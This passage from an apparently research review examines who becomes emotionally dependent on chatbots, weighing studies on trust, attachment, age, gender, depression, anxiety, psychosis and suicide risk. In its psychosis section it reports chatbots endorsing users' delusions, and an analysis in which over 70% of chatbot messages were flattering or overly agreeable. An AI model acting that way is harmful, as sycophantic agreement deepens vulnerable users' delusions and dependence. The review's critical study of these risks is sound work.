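The trial gives less support to the idea that seeing a chatbot as human makes people dependent. Participants who saw the chatbot as a friend were slightly more dependent (β = 0.04), as were those who felt that it shared their emotions (β = 0.04), but those who rated it as more human were not (β = −0.02). The model included 47 predictors, so we would expect about two to reach significance for dependence by chance. The results for friendship and shared emotions could be due to chance, though the result for trust is less likely to be.

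The lack of a link with humanness could easily be misleading too, because the same model included separate ratings of how natural, lifelike and conscious the chatbot seemed. These ratings presumably overlap a great deal, and when several similar predictors are in one model, each can look unimportant even if they matter together.

### Whether trust causes dependence or is part of it

Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the trial, at about the same time as the final measure of dependence, so the trial can't show which came first any better than a one-time survey could. Participants might have become dependent because they trusted ChatGPT, or come to trust it because they had relied on it for a month without problems.

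Researchers disagree about whether trust usually comes before attachment. Traditional theories treat trust as a condition for attachment. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that attachment may come first with conversational AI, because people can bond with a chatbot through pleasant conversations before thinking much about whether it is reliable. In *I love you, my AI companion! Do you?*, Ng, Wan and colleagues avoid the question of order by treating "emotional trust" as one component of attachment to an AI companion.

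People trust chatbots to do different things. Nora trusts ChatGPT to correct her phrasing, and she would go back to her dictionary if it started making mistakes. Piet trusts it to answer at midnight without thinking less of him. The users in Petrova's report had a similar trust to Piet's, because they relied on the AI not to judge them or leak their secrets. Someone who believes ChatGPT is the only listener who will never be annoyed might be distressed during an outage. Believing that it is accurate could lead to practical over-reliance, but it is hard to see why that belief would cause the same distress.

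That second belief is so close to dependence that calling it a cause may not explain much. If Piet trusts only ChatGPT with his feelings, he already needs it more than most people do. But someone can also fully trust a chatbot to be patient and rarely want to talk to it, just as most people trust the fire brigade without thinking about it every day. Most emotional dependence probably requires this kind of trust, but the trust alone is far from enough to cause it.

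Perceived friendship raises the same problem, and some questionnaires make it worse. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding (2026)* presents a scale in which seeing an AI as one's "emotional companion" counts as a sign of emotional dependence. A study using that scale would almost certainly find that people who see the AI as a friend are more dependent, because the two questions are nearly the same. The trial's five statements about dependence don't mention friendship or trust, so its results are not circular in this way.

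An experiment could help settle whether trust leads to dependence. Researchers could show half of a group of new users how often the chatbot makes mistakes or contradicts itself, check that this lowered their trust, and compare dependence in the two halves a few months later. They would need to lower emotional trust as well as trust in the chatbot's accuracy, perhaps by explaining that it would respond just as warmly to anyone. If people believed this and became dependent anyway, trust would look more like a by-product.

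### Whether it is attachment in the full sense

Researchers often use "attachment" loosely, to mean liking something and not wanting to lose it. De Freitas argues that users' relationships with companion chatbots meet all the stricter criteria of attachment theory: seeking closeness, distress at separation, a safe haven and a secure base.

There is good evidence that users feel close to chatbots, at least to Replika. In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone else except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. In another, based on interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked or made it part of their bedtime routine.

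Distress at separation is harder to interpret, since people also get upset when they lose their phones. De Freitas and his co-authors tried to distinguish grief from ordinary annoyance by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app or a car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. These are predictions by people still using Replika, and people do not always predict their own grief well. Still, we would expect this difference between disappointment and mourning if the bond were a real attachment.

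Companion chatbots also seem to work as a safe haven, because people turn to them when upset and feel better for a while. The evidence that they work as a secure base is much weaker, as De Freitas acknowledges. He cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions, and a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university. But teenagers can also practise social interactions in front of a mirror, and that doesn't make the mirror a secure base. Researchers would need to show that people attempt harder things because they know the chatbot will be there afterwards.

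In attachment theory, a secure base makes a person more independent. Piet wants to be near ChatGPT, turns to it for comfort and is distressed without it, but he hasn't become braver about phone calls, and he has given up ringing his sister. He seems to have most features of an attachment, but not the one that would help him manage by himself. Someone else might feel just as close to Replika and find it easier to make friends as a result. The two would get similar scores on a questionnaire that covered only closeness and comfort.

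De Freitas argues that AI companions also engage a caregiving system, separate from attachment, that makes people want to look after someone who seems vulnerable. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* includes guilt about neglecting the AI, but most studies of attachment style measure only the user's own need for comfort. De Freitas predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will draw people away from their human relationships, even after researchers account for how much comfort users seek from it. If he is right, some people at risk will be those used to looking after others, and researchers would not identify them with a questionnaire about fear of rejection.

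## Age and gender

Much of the public worry about chatbots concerns teenagers. They probably use chatbots for company and comfort more than adults do, which would make dependence more common among them even if they were no more susceptible. Researchers have hardly tested whether a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot is more likely to become dependent than a 40-year-old who does the same. Among adults, older users have tended to score slightly higher on measures of dependence.

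### How many young people use chatbots for company

Two American surveys published in October 2026 covered people aged 9 to 17. The advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 young people, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises the results. 65% had used AI in their free time, including 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds, and 47% of all teenagers used it at least weekly. The mental health group JED Foundation surveyed 5,500 school students. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

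The 65% is probably lower than the 90% because Common Sense Media asked only about free time, which leaves out homework. It would still include a child who asks ChatGPT about dinosaurs, so it doesn't measure companionship. JED's two-thirds comes closer to measuring that but is still very broad. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would presumably count, and so would someone who talks to a Character.AI boyfriend every night.

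The word "companion" is similarly confusing. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite a survey in which about three quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. Their definition includes ChatGPT and Claude when young people use them to talk about their day, share feelings or role-play. Only about a third reported using AI for social relationships, which is probably closer to what most parents imagine when they hear that a teenager has an AI companion.

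Fewer adults seem to use chatbots this way. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, fewer than a third of adults reported any social use. Suh and colleagues cite another survey in which more than a quarter of adults had used AI as a personal therapist. The surveys asked different questions, and a worried message about a test might not count as social use. If everyone answered the same question, the gap between these figures and JED's two-thirds would probably shrink but not disappear.

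In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought chatbots help them (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Opinions differed by age, but they were opinions about other people's use, so they aren't evidence of who becomes dependent.

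Common Sense Media came close to measuring dependence when it asked young people to name the one platform they couldn't live without. ChatGPT was the choice of 4%, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot". These results suggest that most young users are not very attached to chatbots, although a teenager who needed both YouTube and ChatGPT could name only one. Some of the 4% may also have needed ChatGPT for homework rather than for emotional support.

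### The developmental argument

Adolescents are a greater concern than adults because they might become dependent more easily and because dependence might do them more harm.

Young adolescents are still learning to work out what others think and feel, and they are very sensitive to how their classmates treat them. Kim and colleagues add that young adolescents tend to know less about AI than older ones and are more likely to attribute human qualities to it. Some children under 15 describe a chatbot as a friend much like their human friends. Heng and Zhang found that adults who saw AI as human reported more problematic use. If the same is true of children, a 12-year-old whose friends have left her out may be at greater risk than an adult in the same situation.

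Dependence may do more harm to adolescents than to adults because adolescents are still learning to handle disagreements, mostly by having them. A companion chatbot can let them rehearse a difficult conversation, but it can also help them avoid it. Piet has lost touch with his sister, but he presumably still knows how to apologise after a quarrel. A 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may never learn. This would justify special concern about teenagers even if they were no more likely than adults to become dependent.

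Both arguments are plausible, but they rest mainly on what psychologists know about adolescence in general. Testing the first would require giving the same questionnaire about emotional dependence to teenagers and adults who use chatbots in similar ways. Testing the second would require following adolescents for several years to see how well they get on with other people. The existing studies of adolescents and chatbots are much more limited.

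### Which adolescents prefer a warmer chatbot

Kim and colleagues tested whether adolescents are drawn to the kind of chatbot that might encourage dependence. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read, in random order, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

In one conversation the chatbot used a "relational" style, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the other it used a plainer style, which the researchers call "transparent", and said that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students find helpful. Both versions were supportive and encouraged the student to speak to the group.

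Among the 253 adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots and were sure of their choice, 66.8% preferred the relational one, 13.8% preferred the plain one and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the relational chatbot and 28.8% the plain one. Including the 31 adolescents who wanted neither or weren't sure, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot.

The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer than the plainer one (3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83), more human (4.03 and 3.30) and more trustworthy (3.95 and 3.64). The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, so a plainer chatbot may well seem a little less helpful to young people.

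The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious and stressed than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. These adolescents also had worse relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

Kim and colleagues describe the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but their anxiety was close to average. They scored 51.3 on a scale where the reference population averages 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the plain chatbot averaged 44.9, about half a standard deviation below the reference average. The gap between the groups may therefore be due more to low anxiety among the few who preferred the plain chatbot than to high anxiety among the many who preferred the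 relational one.

Preferring a conversation is also very different from depending on a chatbot. The participants only read the conversations, and the whole survey took about 15 minutes. The student's lines also differed slightly between the two versions (the day was "awful" in one and "wasn't good" in the other), which could have made the relational conversation feel more emotional regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

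The experiment provides little evidence that younger people are more susceptible. The paper is inconsistent about whether parents chose a chatbot for themselves or for their child, so their answers may reflect caution about their children rather than their own preferences. Among the adolescents, younger participants trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did (r = −0.15 between age and trust). But they also rated the plain chatbot slightly more likable and helpful than older participants did, so they may have given higher ratings in general.

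### Teenagers' own accounts of overreliance

Teenagers who already rely on chatbots describe stronger feelings. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17. The Reddit users described companion chatbots as a source of comfort and a place to explore who they were or practise for real relationships. They also described needing the chatbot, replacing people with it and falling behind at school.

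Some teenagers reported feeling guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. Guilt and obligation belong to the submissive side of dependence. These accounts suggest that a teenager can fully understand what a chatbot is and still be upset when the service goes down or a character changes.

Forum posts are good for discovering experiences like these because people bring up things a researcher might not think to ask about. The posts came from 3,523 authors, so a few prolific writers can't account for the results. But most authors contributed only one post, which means the study can't show how anyone's reliance developed.

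The posts can't show how common overreliance is either. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords to select about 1% of them, giving extra weight to combinations such as attachment and distress. They then instructed a language model to pick out quotations, prioritising subjects such as dependence and difficulty stopping. This is a sensible way to study overreliance, but it guarantees that the final collection contains a lot of it.

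The writers' ages are also uncertain, because a language model inferred them from the text and nobody verified them. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenagers' were correctly labelled, but it missed about a quarter of those it should have labelled that way. It used references to school, parents and exams as evidence that the writer was a teenager. A 16-year-old who wrote about falling grades was therefore more likely to be included than one who never mentioned school, which could make trouble at school look more common than it is.

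The study by Namvarpour and colleagues is good evidence that some teenagers become dependent on chatbots, but it can't show that they do so more easily than adults, because it didn't compare their posts with adults' posts. Adult Replika users have also described looking after a chatbot's supposed needs, so this kind of guilt isn't limited to teenagers.

### Why older adults might score higher

If youth made people susceptible, we might expect the youngest adults to score highest. The follow-up studies of adults found the opposite.

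| Study | Ages of participants | Outcome | Coefficient for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Average 39.9 | Emotional dependence after four weeks | 0.02 |
| Suh and colleagues | 85% were 26 to 55 | Problematic use a year later | 0.24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 to 66, median 26 | Intensity of use a year later | 0.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 to 66, median 26 | Use for companionship a year later | 0.12 |

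The coefficients are all positive, meaning that older participants scored higher, but they measure different things and aren't directly comparable. The coefficient from the OpenAI and MIT trial is tiny. If it refers to a difference of one standard deviation in age, about 12 years, someone 40 years older would score less than 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. The coefficient from Suh and colleagues' study of motives is more substantial and works out at roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for every 11 years.

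The two coefficients from the Character.AI study are small and barely statistically significant, and they concern use rather than dependence. Age did not significantly predict how much people disclosed about themselves or whether they kept using chatbots.

We can't infer much about teenagers from these findings, because the studies recruited adults. Only three of the 114 participants in Suh and colleagues' study were under 26. The risk could easily be high at 14, fall by 30 and rise again by 50. The trial's participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, whereas the young people in Common Sense Media's survey spent about an hour with AI on the days they used it.

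Part of the explanation may be who chooses to use these products. A 20-year-old might join Character.AI because all her friends have. A 50-year-old is more likely to have joined for a particular reason, such as a divorce. If so, an app's older users would be unusually needy, even if people in general don't become more susceptible with age. This explanation works less well for the trial, because the researchers required everyone to use ChatGPT.

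Dropout could also distort the results, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The people who stayed in Suh and colleagues' study were considerably older than those who left, while those who returned in the Character.AI study were slightly younger than the original sample (28.7 years on average, compared with 30.2). Older people scored higher in both studies despite these opposite shifts in age. However, some of the young people who left Suh and colleagues' study may have had serious problems.

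Another possibility is that people of different ages answer the questions differently. In Suh and colleagues' study, older participants reported more problematic use, but age was almost unrelated to how often people used AI (r = 0.05) or how much they used it for emotional purposes (r = 0.01). A 55-year-old who opens ChatGPT ten times a day may worry about a habit that a 25-year-old would consider normal.

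The questionnaires may also miss some of what young people mean by dependence, since the young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent did not score as dependent. Most of them meant practical reliance, but a low score still doesn't prove that nothing is wrong with a young person's chatbot use.

By contrast, in the addiction studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, younger users were at greater risk. Age seems to be only weakly and inconsistently related to dependence among adults, so it isn't safe to assume that people grow out of the risk.

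### People over 60

Hardly anyone in the follow-up studies was over 65, but *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used AI for company or reassurance, or to share everyday experiences or express their feelings. A quarter of these users did so at least five days a week.

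A third of users had a small social network, compared with 17% of non-users. Recent bereavement made little difference: 19% of users and 17% of non-users had lost someone in the past year.

The survey measured dependence separately from use, with four statements about relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when the usual app is unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and struggling to manage emotions without them. Users averaged 2.69 out of 5. This is much higher than the average of 1.45 in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but the trial used different statements, and everyone who answered the Guangzhou statements already used AI for company.

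Users were about 1.2 points less lonely than non-users on a scale from 3 to 9, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as health, income and social networks. Among users, each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. A user who scored 4 for dependence would be about 1.5 points lonelier than a similar user who scored 2, which is more than the average difference between users and non-users. How often people used AI had no clear relationship with loneliness.

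A community worker who knew only that a 75-year-old widow talks to a chatbot every day would therefore have little idea whether to worry. Asking how she feels when the app stops working would be more useful. This is a practical question because 44 of the 168 users needed help to operate the app and could lose access whenever their helper was away.

The survey can't show whether loneliness or dependence came first. The researchers also recruited through community health centres, which would miss people who rarely leave home. Because all participants were at least 60, the results can't show whether older people are more susceptible than younger ones.

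### Gender

The findings on gender are mixed, and none of the differences is large. In the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial, women socialized less with other people than men did by the end, after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much participants socialized at the start. Socializing less is not the same as being dependent, and ChatGPT may not have caused the difference.

On Character.AI, men later reported more use for companionship than women who had started out using the app in similar ways (β = 0.20). They did not use it more intensively or disclose significantly more about themselves. Judging by the percentages Zhang and colleagues give, about 32% of men answered the second survey, compared with 40% of women, so the result depends heavily on the correction for dropout.

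Other studies weakly support the idea that boys and men are more drawn to chatbots socially. Boys in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt a little closer to the relational chatbot than girls did (r = 0.16), even though the girls reported more stress, anxiety and isolation. The addiction studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review also found a higher risk among men. But gender was unrelated to problematic use in Suh and colleagues' study (r = 0.01), and in Guangzhou about 40% of the women and 38% of the men used AI for company.

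There is very little evidence about non-binary people. They made up 8.7% of those who returned to the Character.AI study, or about 38 people. Compared with women, they later used chatbots less intensively (β = −0.39) and disclosed less (β = −0.41). Their odds of still using chatbots were about a third of women's, with a plausible range from about a sixth to three quarters. These estimates are very imprecise because the group was so small, and a handful of different answers could change them considerably.

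## Depression, anxiety and other mental health conditions

People in serious distress often turn to chatbots for help. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a survey of 584 generative AI users in Israel. Among those with severe psychological distress, 47% had turned to AI for help, compared with 29.3% of the whole sample, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *In an Israeli Survey, 47% of AI Users Who Reported Severe Distress Turned to It for Support*.

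These figures include anyone who had done so at least once, even someone who only asked ChatGPT how to get to sleep before a funeral. They show that distressed people are more exposed, because more of them seek support from chatbots. It is harder to establish whether a mental health condition also makes people more susceptible, and the likely reasons differ from one condition to another.

### Depression

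Depression makes the usual sources of comfort harder to reach. Someone who can't face getting dressed to meet a friend can still write to a chatbot from bed, and may feel a little better afterwards. If the chatbot is their only relief that day, they could well come to need it.

The best early evidence on whether depression and anxiety come before dependence on AI or after it is from China. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed school pupils in spring and again in autumn, and 3,843 (average age 13) answered both times. They filled in standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety and rated five statements about dependence on AI, such as having tried and failed to cut down, or feeling anxious and upset without it.

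The researchers then used each pupil's spring answers to predict the autumn ones. Among pupils who were equally dependent in spring, the more depressed ones tended to be more dependent by autumn (standardized β = 0.104), as would be expected if depression leads to dependence. Anxiety had a similar but weaker effect (β = 0.078). Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn (β = 0.018 for both).

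Researchers usually call an effect of 0.104 medium-sized for this kind of model, but it is small in everyday terms. A pupil one standard deviation above average in depression would score about 0.07 points higher for dependence on a four-point scale. Judging by the paper's statistics, the effect of dependence on depression could be as high as about 0.045, so the study can rule out a large effect on the average pupil's mood, but not a small one.

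Pupils' reasons for using AI partly explained the link between depression and dependence. Pupils who were more depressed became slightly more likely to use AI to escape problems or avoid being alone, and pupils with these motives tended to become more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. But Suh and colleagues gave adults the same questionnaire about motives and found that even practical motives predicted problematic use a year later.

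It is less clear what the pupils depended on, because the questionnaire's definition of AI included Siri, smart speakers and service robots as well as chatbots. A child who got upset when the family's speaker broke could score highly. Huang and colleagues place both surveys in 2022, but the definition mentions ChatGPT, released at the end of that November, and ERNIE Bot, released the following year. Either the dates are wrong or not all the pupils saw the definition as printed.

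The study's estimates that 17% of pupils were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn also call for caution, because they include everyone who averaged more than 2 out of 4. A pupil who disagreed with four of the statements and agreed with the fifth would average 2.2 and count as dependent.

A hidden cause of both depression and AI use could also explain the result. For example, a pupil whose parents constantly belittle her might be depressed all year and gradually spend more time with AI, without the depression causing the increase. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI, and that anxiety accounted for only a small part of the link between abuse and dependence.

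One-off surveys give mixed results on depression. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, found small associations between dependence and both anxiety and depression. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found no significant association with depression, and its small association with anxiety disappeared after the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and academic factors.

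These studies may disagree partly because some students depend on chatbots for coursework rather than companionship. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes research in which depressed Chinese students were more likely to use AI for companionship but not for learning. In another study it describes, young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it to learn and explore were less so. A questionnaire that combines both kinds of use could easily find no link with depression or anxiety. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* proposes that loneliness may also explain some of the link between depression and using AI for companionship.

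Suh and colleagues' one-year follow-up found no reliable link between mental health conditions and problematic use. But with 114 participants, it had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one among the Chinese pupils, and would have needed more than 700 for a four in five chance. The study also grouped all conditions together, so conditions that make no difference could have diluted a strong effect of depression.

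The Chinese study is therefore still the better guide, and it suggests that depression raises the risk of dependence slightly.

### Whether dependence makes people's mental health worse

Later studies that followed people over time have not settled whether dependence on AI also affects mental health. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, asked 1,451 Chinese students about their dependence on AI in January and their anxiety in June. Dependence did not directly predict anxiety (β = −0.030). More dependent students were slightly less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings in March, and students who avoided them less were much less anxious in June. Overall, the more dependent students were, if anything, slightly less anxious.

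The researchers did not measure anxiety in January, so this seemingly reassuring result doesn't show whether anyone's anxiety had changed, or whether the calmer students had relied on AI more from the start. The scale was also about needing AI for studying and decisions, which is closer to Nora's reliance than to Piet's.

Hu's study of vocational students points the other way, because those who felt more supported by chatbots reported more social anxiety about eight weeks later. Heavy use of Character.AI had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. None of these three studies repeated the Chinese test with a measure of emotional dependence.

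*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people's writing on Reddit changed after they started posting about Replika. The researchers found users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything those users had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then used software trained on forums about loneliness, depression and suicide to estimate how much of the users' writing resembled posts from those forums.

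The researchers estimated what would have happened without Replika by comparing 1,984 of these users with three other groups. They matched people on how much they had posted, the words they used and how distressed they had seemed beforehand. They subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if suicidal language rose from 4% to 5% of Replika users' posts and fell from 4% to 3.8% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 1.2 percentage points. The table shows the actual estimates, which also appear to be in percentage points. All are statistically significant.

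| Replika users compared with | Loneliness | Depression | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| People in forums about voice assistants | 0.58 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| People who did not post about AI | 0.44 | 1.67 | 0.61 |

The paper's figures for each group suggest that lonely language rose by only about 3% among Replika users, while it fell by between 30% and 47% in the comparison groups. Most of the difference therefore comes from the comparison groups seeming less lonely, rather than from Replika users becoming much lonelier. Suicidal language rose by about 12% among Replika users and fell in all three comparison groups.

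The matching might have caused some of this. To match the Replika users' apparent distress, the researchers may have picked members of other forums who were having an unusually bad year. Their posts would tend to return to normal the next year whether or not Replika has any effect. Yuan and colleagues report that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which is some evidence against this explanation.

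People also tend to start using a companion during difficult periods. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary of the study, notes that many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to one during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A woman who downloads Replika the week her marriage ends will probably write sadder posts over the next year than over the previous one. The study's posts also seem to include those in the Replika forums, where explaining why one wanted a companion would count as lonely language.

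The interviews support the worry about social withdrawal. One user no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", but others used their companions to practise difficult conversations with people. The researchers say their findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support helps or harms people. The study gives reason to suspect that companions prolong some users' distress, but the researchers can't distinguish this effect from the problems that led those users to Replika.

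### Social anxiety

People with social anxiety fear that others will judge them. A chatbot lets them talk without that fear and take as long as they like to reply. Piet's difficult phone calls are a mild example. If he writes to ChatGPT instead of making a call, he never finds out that the call would have gone fine, and he will dread the next one just as much.

The best-known study is by Hu and co-authors and is separate from the one of vocational students. According to Suh and colleagues and Yan, Hu's study found that social anxiety was associated with problematic use of conversational AI indirectly, through loneliness and rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over the same worries. A student who is too nervous to join a conversation at lunch might spend the evening alone, replay the moment in her head and open a chatbot to stop thinking about it.

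This is believable, but Hu and co-authors measured everything at once, and a path model can't recover the order of events from a single survey. Suppose anxiety and loneliness have a correlation of 0.5, and loneliness and problematic use have a correlation of 0.4. If anxiety affects problematic use only through loneliness, the correlation between anxiety and problematic use should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But it should also be 0.2 if problematic use makes people lonely and loneliness makes them anxious. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to choose the causal direction before fitting the model.

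In *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 undergraduates and used a different order, with loneliness leading to social anxiety and weaker self-control. Both models could be partly right, since anxious people may avoid company and lonely people may become more nervous around others. But neither survey can show whether treating social anxiety would reduce problematic use.

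The link also seems to depend on how supported people feel. In *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological*, another one-off survey, the association between social anxiety and chatbot dependence was modestly weaker among people who felt well supported by others.

Huang and colleagues' study doesn't fill this gap, because its anxiety questionnaire measured general worry and nervousness. A boy who worries constantly about his mother's health may be comfortable with his classmates. The evidence is therefore weaker for social anxiety than for depression. Dagnino and colleagues found that both conditions were consistently associated with compulsive AI use, but they did not list either among the main factors associated with emotional dependence.

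### Psychosis and mania

Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, often through delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. In mania, people have abnormally high energy, sleep very little and may believe that they have extraordinary abilities. The main worry with both conditions is that a chatbot will agree with such beliefs. If a man told a friend that he had found a hidden code in his bank statements, the friend would probably look worried or change the subject. A chatbot might praise his insight and offer to analyse more statements, which would give him new "evidence" and a reason to continue.

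OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many people with these conditions would use ChatGPT anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill. The estimate also has the same problems with false alarms as OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment.

Research on chatbots and psychosis is at a much earlier stage than research on chatbots and depression. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) included 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, of which 36 were about dependence and only seven about "AI psychosis". They describe the work on psychosis as largely conceptual and focused on rare clinical cases.

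The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that invited people to report harm through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports. About half came from the affected people, and most of the rest came from relatives and partners. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In about half of those, the chatbot had apparently endorsed the person's beliefs.

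Of the 185 people, 11 (5.9%) reportedly had a previous diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. This may understate how many had a known vulnerability, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experiences, 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder and more than half mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis. The clinicians suspected that 44.9% of all cases were a first episode of a new illness, but they often disagreed about which ones.

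Morrin and colleagues stress that these are unverified reports from people who already believed a chatbot had done harm. The reports can't show how often this happens, or whether people with bipolar disorder are more likely than others to become dependent.

The reports help show that delusion and dependence are different problems. The clinicians noted compulsive use in only 13.0% of them, although some people may not have mentioned it. The man with the bank statements might use ChatGPT as a research assistant without needing comfort from it, while Piet needs ChatGPT badly but understands what it is.

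Delusions and emotional dependence can also occur together. The most common theme among the delusional cases was that the AI was conscious, and someone who believes that a chatbot is a living being who would suffer without them will find it very hard to leave. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on a Stanford-led analysis of 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable, and delusions seemed to grow particularly as users formed close emotional bonds with the chatbots. The analysis had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots are just as agreeable with everyone else.

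### Autism and ADHD

Some autistic people might find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person because they don't have to interpret facial expressions or tone of voice. People with ADHD who are impulsive could find it hard to stop chatting, because a chatbot replies at once and usually offers something further to discuss.

Morrin and colleagues' reports offer only weak evidence of a link with neurodevelopmental conditions, which include autism and ADHD. Of the 95 people who described their own experiences, 21 (22.1%) mentioned such a diagnosis. We can't say whether this is unusually high without knowing how many similar chatbot users have one. People who already have a diagnosis may also be more likely to find a support group and fill in its form. Impulsivity did not reliably predict problematic use in Suh and colleagues' small sample, but being impulsive is not the same as having ADHD.

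### Suicidal thoughts

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, the same percentage it gave for heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI says only that its categories overlap, so the matching percentages don't show that the same people are in both groups. At 800 million weekly users, the two groups together could contain from 1.2 million people, if they overlap completely, to 2.4 million.

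Suicide risk and emotional dependence on a chatbot can occur separately. A teenager might tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts the first time she uses it, because it happens to be open on her laptop. The main concern then is how ChatGPT responds that night. Several lawsuits filed after deaths also concern its responses. Someone else might depend on Replika for years without ever being suicidal.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (about 3%) said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them are right, this is a major benefit that anyone who wants to restrict companion chatbots should take seriously.

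The survey can't show how many of them are right, because suicidal thoughts often come and go, and some would have passed anyway. It also left out anyone who had tried Replika in a crisis and deleted it, and it had no comparison group of equally distressed students who didn't use the app.

Better-controlled evidence of benefit comes mostly from chatbots designed for treatment. Suh and colleagues cite studies in which such programs reduced depression and distress, though the long-term effects remain uncertain. Diel and colleagues note that these trials usually involve clinical oversight or special safeguards, while most reported harms involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone. A good result for a supervised program is therefore weak evidence of how talking to ChatGPT alone every night affects someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes both harms and possible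 therapeutic uses, and describes the evidence as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

People may come to depend on a chatbot that helps them through a crisis. One of the 30 students might reasonably conclude that Replika saved her and turn to it whenever her suicidal thoughts return. Her dependence could be protecting her as long as Replika keeps helping. But she would be in more danger than most users if the app went down or its personality suddenly changed, so she would also need someone else to call.

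## How product design changes the risk

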